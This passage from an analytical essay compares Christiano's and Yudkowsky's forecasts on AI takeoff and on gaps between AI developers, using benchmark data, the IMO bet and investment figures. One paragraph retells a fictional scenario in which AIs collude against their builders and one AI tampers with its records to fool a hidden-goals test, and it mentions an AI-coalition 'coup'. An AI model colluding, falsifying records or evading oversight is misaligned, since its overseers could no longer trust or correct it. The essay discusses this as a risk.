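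These calculations leave out most of what other people would do in response to a project taking the lead. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is a fictional scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo. Its leading company is just one month ahead of two American rivals. The lead grows for a while, but then China steals the company's best model, the two rivals merge, and the US government makes the leader sell them most of its computers. Real companies and governments could do all three of these things, and none of them requires those behind to catch up through research.

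### What this means for AI safety

Kokotajlo cared about leads partly because a careful project might use one well, for instance to help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AGI projects. A project might hope to do something like this with a restricted AI, which its builders limit to a few abilities because they don't trust it with more.

If Christiano is right, this probably won't work. Competitors a few months behind would soon have AIs without those limits, and the careful project couldn't force them to stop. If it slowed down to be safe, they would overtake it. It would need an agreement with them, or governments willing to restrain everyone, so coordination matters much more than it would if one project were far ahead. Safety methods also need to be cheap enough that competitors will use them.

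A slow takeoff should make coordination somewhat easier, since governments will have had years to notice what AI can do. Yudkowsky doubts they would use this time well. He pointed out in 2021 that rich countries hadn't rushed to build more vaccine factories during the Covid-19 pandemic once they had most of their own doses.

Humans could also lose control even when projects compete closely. Christiano has described a disaster he calls correlated automation failure, in which many AI systems go wrong together. By 2021, Kokotajlo thought some version of this was the most plausible way for things to end badly, and he compared it to a coup in which powerful AIs form a coalition and take over from the humans. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, AIs from an American and a Chinese company join forces against the people who built them. The US government also has two rival AIs test each other for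 hidden goals, but the more dangerous one tampers with its own records and casts doubt on the other, and the human experts can't tell for certain which to believe.

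## How far apart have the leading projects been?

On public tests, the leading American AI developers have mostly been within a few months of one another since 2024, and the best Chinese developers have been about half a year behind. This is closer to what Christiano expected than to a world where one project finds the path to AGI and nobody else is near it. But the size of the gap depends a lot on the measure, and the strongest models are often missing from the comparison.

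### Why 3% can mean several months

In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. Seven weeks earlier, the gap was around 3%, the lowest on record, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

Both could be right, because a few percent can be a lot of progress. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks (standard tests of AI) into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The original GPT-4, from March 2023, scores 126, and GPT-5.5 Pro, from April 2026, scores 159. GPT-4's score is only 21% lower, despite three years of rapid progress between the two. But the index has no natural zero, so the percentage doesn't mean much.

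Other published percentages are also hard to interpret. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford's AI Index for 2026 had found a gap of 2.7%, slightly below the record low China Daily reported six months later. The two figures presumably come from different measures. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 9% in May and 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). Those figures suggest Chinese models were catching up in mid-2026, but we can't tell from them how long they would need to draw level.

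Epoch AI measures the gap in time instead. For each day since 2023, it counts how long ago the best American model scored no higher than the best Chinese model did that day, treating scores within one point as equal. The American lead has averaged 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14. It was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4.

Epoch AI found that open-weight models, which anyone can download, lagged the leading models by only four months between January and May 2026. In October 2025, it had put the average lag since January 2023 at three months. The four-month figure counts an open-weight model as having caught up unless the older leading model is better by a statistically significant margin. If the open-weight model has to score higher outright, the lag is six months.

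The capability lead was 8 points on average. According to Epoch AI, the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points is about seven months of progress. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so six or seven months is a reasonable estimate for both comparisons. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI 2026) ran its own tests and put DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, about eight months behind.

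Then Moonshot, another Chinese company, announced Kimi K3 in July. It ranked above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until the month before, on Arena's text leaderboard, and it cost 40% less. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the American lead might have collapsed. But the British and American governments tested the model's hacking skills, and *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found them significantly below those of the newest leading models. Hacking skill is probably more relevant than a text leaderboard ranking to who could take over the world.

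### The leaders and Meta

The American companies were closer to one another. The scores below are Epoch AI's from the end of May 2026, and the last column converts points into months at 14 points a year.

| Developer | Model | Score | Points behind | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.4 | – | – |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 | 2.7 | 2 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.2 | 3.2 | 3 |
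| Meta | Muse Spark | 155.1 | 4.2 | 4 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 | 7.8 | 7 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.6 Max (preview) | 150.2 | 9.2 | 8 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.1 | 149.9 | 9.4 | 8 |

The differences between the four American companies could be mostly noise, since the uncertainty range for GPT-5.5 Pro runs from 156 to 167. On these scores, Google overtook OpenAI in November 2025, lost the lead in December, regained it in February and lost it again in March.

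OpenAI had a clearer lead in late 2024, after it released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. For a while, only OpenAI had such a model on the market. This is a good test of Yudkowsky's argument about secrets. In a 2021 discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano said that big surprises in deep learning were becoming rarer, and that new ideas were increasingly worth about as much as a modest increase in model size. Reasoning was worth more than that, since it let the top score rise by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without it.

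But Anthropic had a higher-scoring model a little over five months after OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024, and Google had one after six and a half. So one company did find something important first, as Yudkowsky would expect, but its competitors caught up within months, as Christiano would expect.

Meta's case shows that investment doesn't guarantee that a company stays close to the lead. At the start of April 2026, its best public model was Llama 4 Maverick, which was a year old and scored about 133. OpenAI had passed that level with o1-mini almost 19 months earlier. Meta then released Muse Spark, which brought it within four months of the top. However, not every competitor had fallen as far behind as Meta, and Meta could still use its money to catch up.

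### Models that nobody outside can test

These figures cover only models that outsiders can test. Epoch AI acknowledges that leading companies sometimes withhold their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Its table includes an unreleased Google DeepMind system for mathematics that has no score.

The effect on the gap is simple to work out. If the leader keeps its models back for some months before releasing them, and the follower does the same, then

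true lead = public lead + leader's delay − follower's delay

If two developers wait equally long to release their models, the public figures give the correct gap between them. But if a closed developer waits six months and an open-weight developer releases everything at once, the closed developer's public lead of four months is really ten. So the public data is more likely to understate the gap between American and Chinese developers than the gaps among American companies, which have similar reasons to hold models back.

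There is evidence that these delays matter. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* describes the White House scrambling to get access to Mythos, an Anthropic model, because of what it could do to critical systems. Public rankings don't cover everything that matters if a government has to ask for access to a model.

Epoch AI mentions another reason why open-weight models might look better than they are. They tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, probably because their developers work harder to raise their public scores.

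Even a perfect benchmark would measure how good a model is, not how powerful its owner is. If two companies have equally good models but one has enough chips to run ten times as many copies, that company is more powerful. It could also do more AI research, so its models would probably soon be better.

### The bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

Yudkowsky and Christiano managed to agree on one bet, about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Christiano set out the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022). He gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold within the time limits in at least one year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, usually the sixth.

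Yudkowsky won. In July 2025, Luong and Lockhart (2025) announced in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that a Google DeepMind model had solved five of the six problems. The IMO's coordinators gave its answers 35 points out of 42, enough for gold. There had been some confusion about the deadline because, as Christiano noted on the page of the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Yudkowsky had spoken of the end of 2025 rather than the contest itself. But the market resolved in Yudkowsky's favour, and according to a commenter on the original post, Christiano confirmed the result. No AI solved the sixth problem that year, so Christiano's 4% forecast held up.

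Yudkowsky had given what happened twice the probability that Christiano had, so the result favours him by a factor of two, or one bit. If no AI had won gold, the result would have favoured Christiano by a factor of only about 1.1 (0.92/0.84). Christiano had written that losing might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, which is a large change for one contest. However, he also thought the bet was weak evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, since people had never invested much in AI that proves theorems.

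The contest seems to support Christiano better on how close projects are. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reported that OpenAI announced a gold-level result on the same weekend, although it hadn't officially entered. Its model solved the same five problems. The matching scores are limited evidence that the projects were close, because the problems were poorly suited to comparing the models. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that those five were no harder than problems AI could already solve, and that the sixth was much harder than anything it had solved. One model could therefore have been a good deal stronger than the other and still have got the same score.

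### Chips, coding and investment

Some of the other forecasts that Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed in 2021 are about money, and they are harder to score.

Christiano predicted that Nvidia would lose its large markup, that AI developers would eventually move away from its graphics chips, and that its shares would do worse than those of other companies exposed to AI, suggesting the chipmaker TSMC for comparison. He had already lost a similar bet over the previous year, but said he liked it even more for the next one. The two companies were worth about the same when he made the prediction, but by October 2025 Nvidia was worth over three times as much. In July 2026, American AI companies were still relying on plentiful Nvidia chips, according to Bloomberg Intelligence. Whatever has happened to its markup, Nvidia has kept its lead in a market that everyone knew was valuable. This counts against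 Christiano, but Yudkowsky can't claim it as a success because he had said he had no prediction of his own.

Christiano suggested that income from Codex, OpenAI's early coding model, would quickly reach a level below $10 million a year and then double every year. From $10 million in 2022, that would give $80 million in 2025. Gwern Branwen's *‘AI economics’ directory* lists a 2025 article by Tong and Dastin on Anthropic reaching $3 billion in annualised revenue. If even 3% of that came from coding, Anthropic alone was earning more from coding than Christiano's forecast for Codex. Neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky predicted this especially well. Christiano's number was probably much too low. That doesn't make Yudkowsky right, because he had offered to bet on income that grew in jumps, and income can grow very fast without jumping. He had also said that he would have no right to be very surprised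 if the technology stagnated for five years, or if programmers everywhere adopted it within two.

Christiano did better on investment. He expected spending on AI to grow enormously before anyone built AGI, and thought that once companies were investing hundreds of billions of dollars, pulling ahead would be hard but possible. Stanford's AI Index puts AI investment at $581.7 billion, according to Caixin Global. The growth is in the direction he predicted, although this figure doesn't measure research spending, which he had estimated at $10 billion a year in 2021. Investment remains below the trillion dollars in a year that he said would move him towards Yudkowsky's view. Yudkowsky had said that trillions invested in this way were close to impossible on his model.

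### Is investment what keeps them close?

*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) counts three leading American companies and dozens of strong Chinese ones. If Christiano is right about the cause, these companies are close together because so many well-funded competitors are making small improvements.

But the followers have often spent far less than the leaders. The best evidence for this is in the amount of computing power used for training, which Epoch AI estimates for some models:

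| Model | Released | Training computation (operations) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.2 |

Moonshot came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months later, with about an eleventh of the computation. It beat Grok 4 with less than an eightieth of the computation. The figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are speculative, and none of the figures include computation used in failed experiments. Still, the errors would have to be huge to change the conclusion that competitors can stay within half a year of the leader without matching its computation. Something must be reducing the computation they need to catch up.

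One possible reason Chinese companies have kept up is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. Ahmed lists a crackdown on distillation, along with export controls on chips, among the reasons they might fall behind. A crackdown would slow them down only if distillation had been helping them.

Chinese companies also help each other, since anyone can download their leading models and build on them. American companies share less, but their employees move between companies. The *‘AI economics’ directory* includes 2025 articles about Meta luring away top researchers, OpenAI rethinking its pay in response, and many of Meta's Llama researchers leaving for the French company Mistral. Less than a year later, Meta released Muse Spark. Hiring probably contributed to its recovery, though it is hard to say how much.

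Chips might explain why American companies are closer to each other than to Chinese ones. The American companies can all buy Nvidia's best products, while export controls restrict what Chinese companies can get. Transformer's claim that chips determine who is ahead seems too strong, given how little xAI gained from using several times more computation than OpenAI. But a shortage of chips could matter more to a company that wants to run millions of AI researchers than to one that wants to train a single good model.

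Some of these explanations are compatible with Christiano's, because a company that sells access to its model, as he would expect, lets competitors distil it. But the leader could choose to keep its best models for its own researchers. Competitors would then have no outputs to train on and would have to make the same discoveries themselves, at something closer to the leader's cost.
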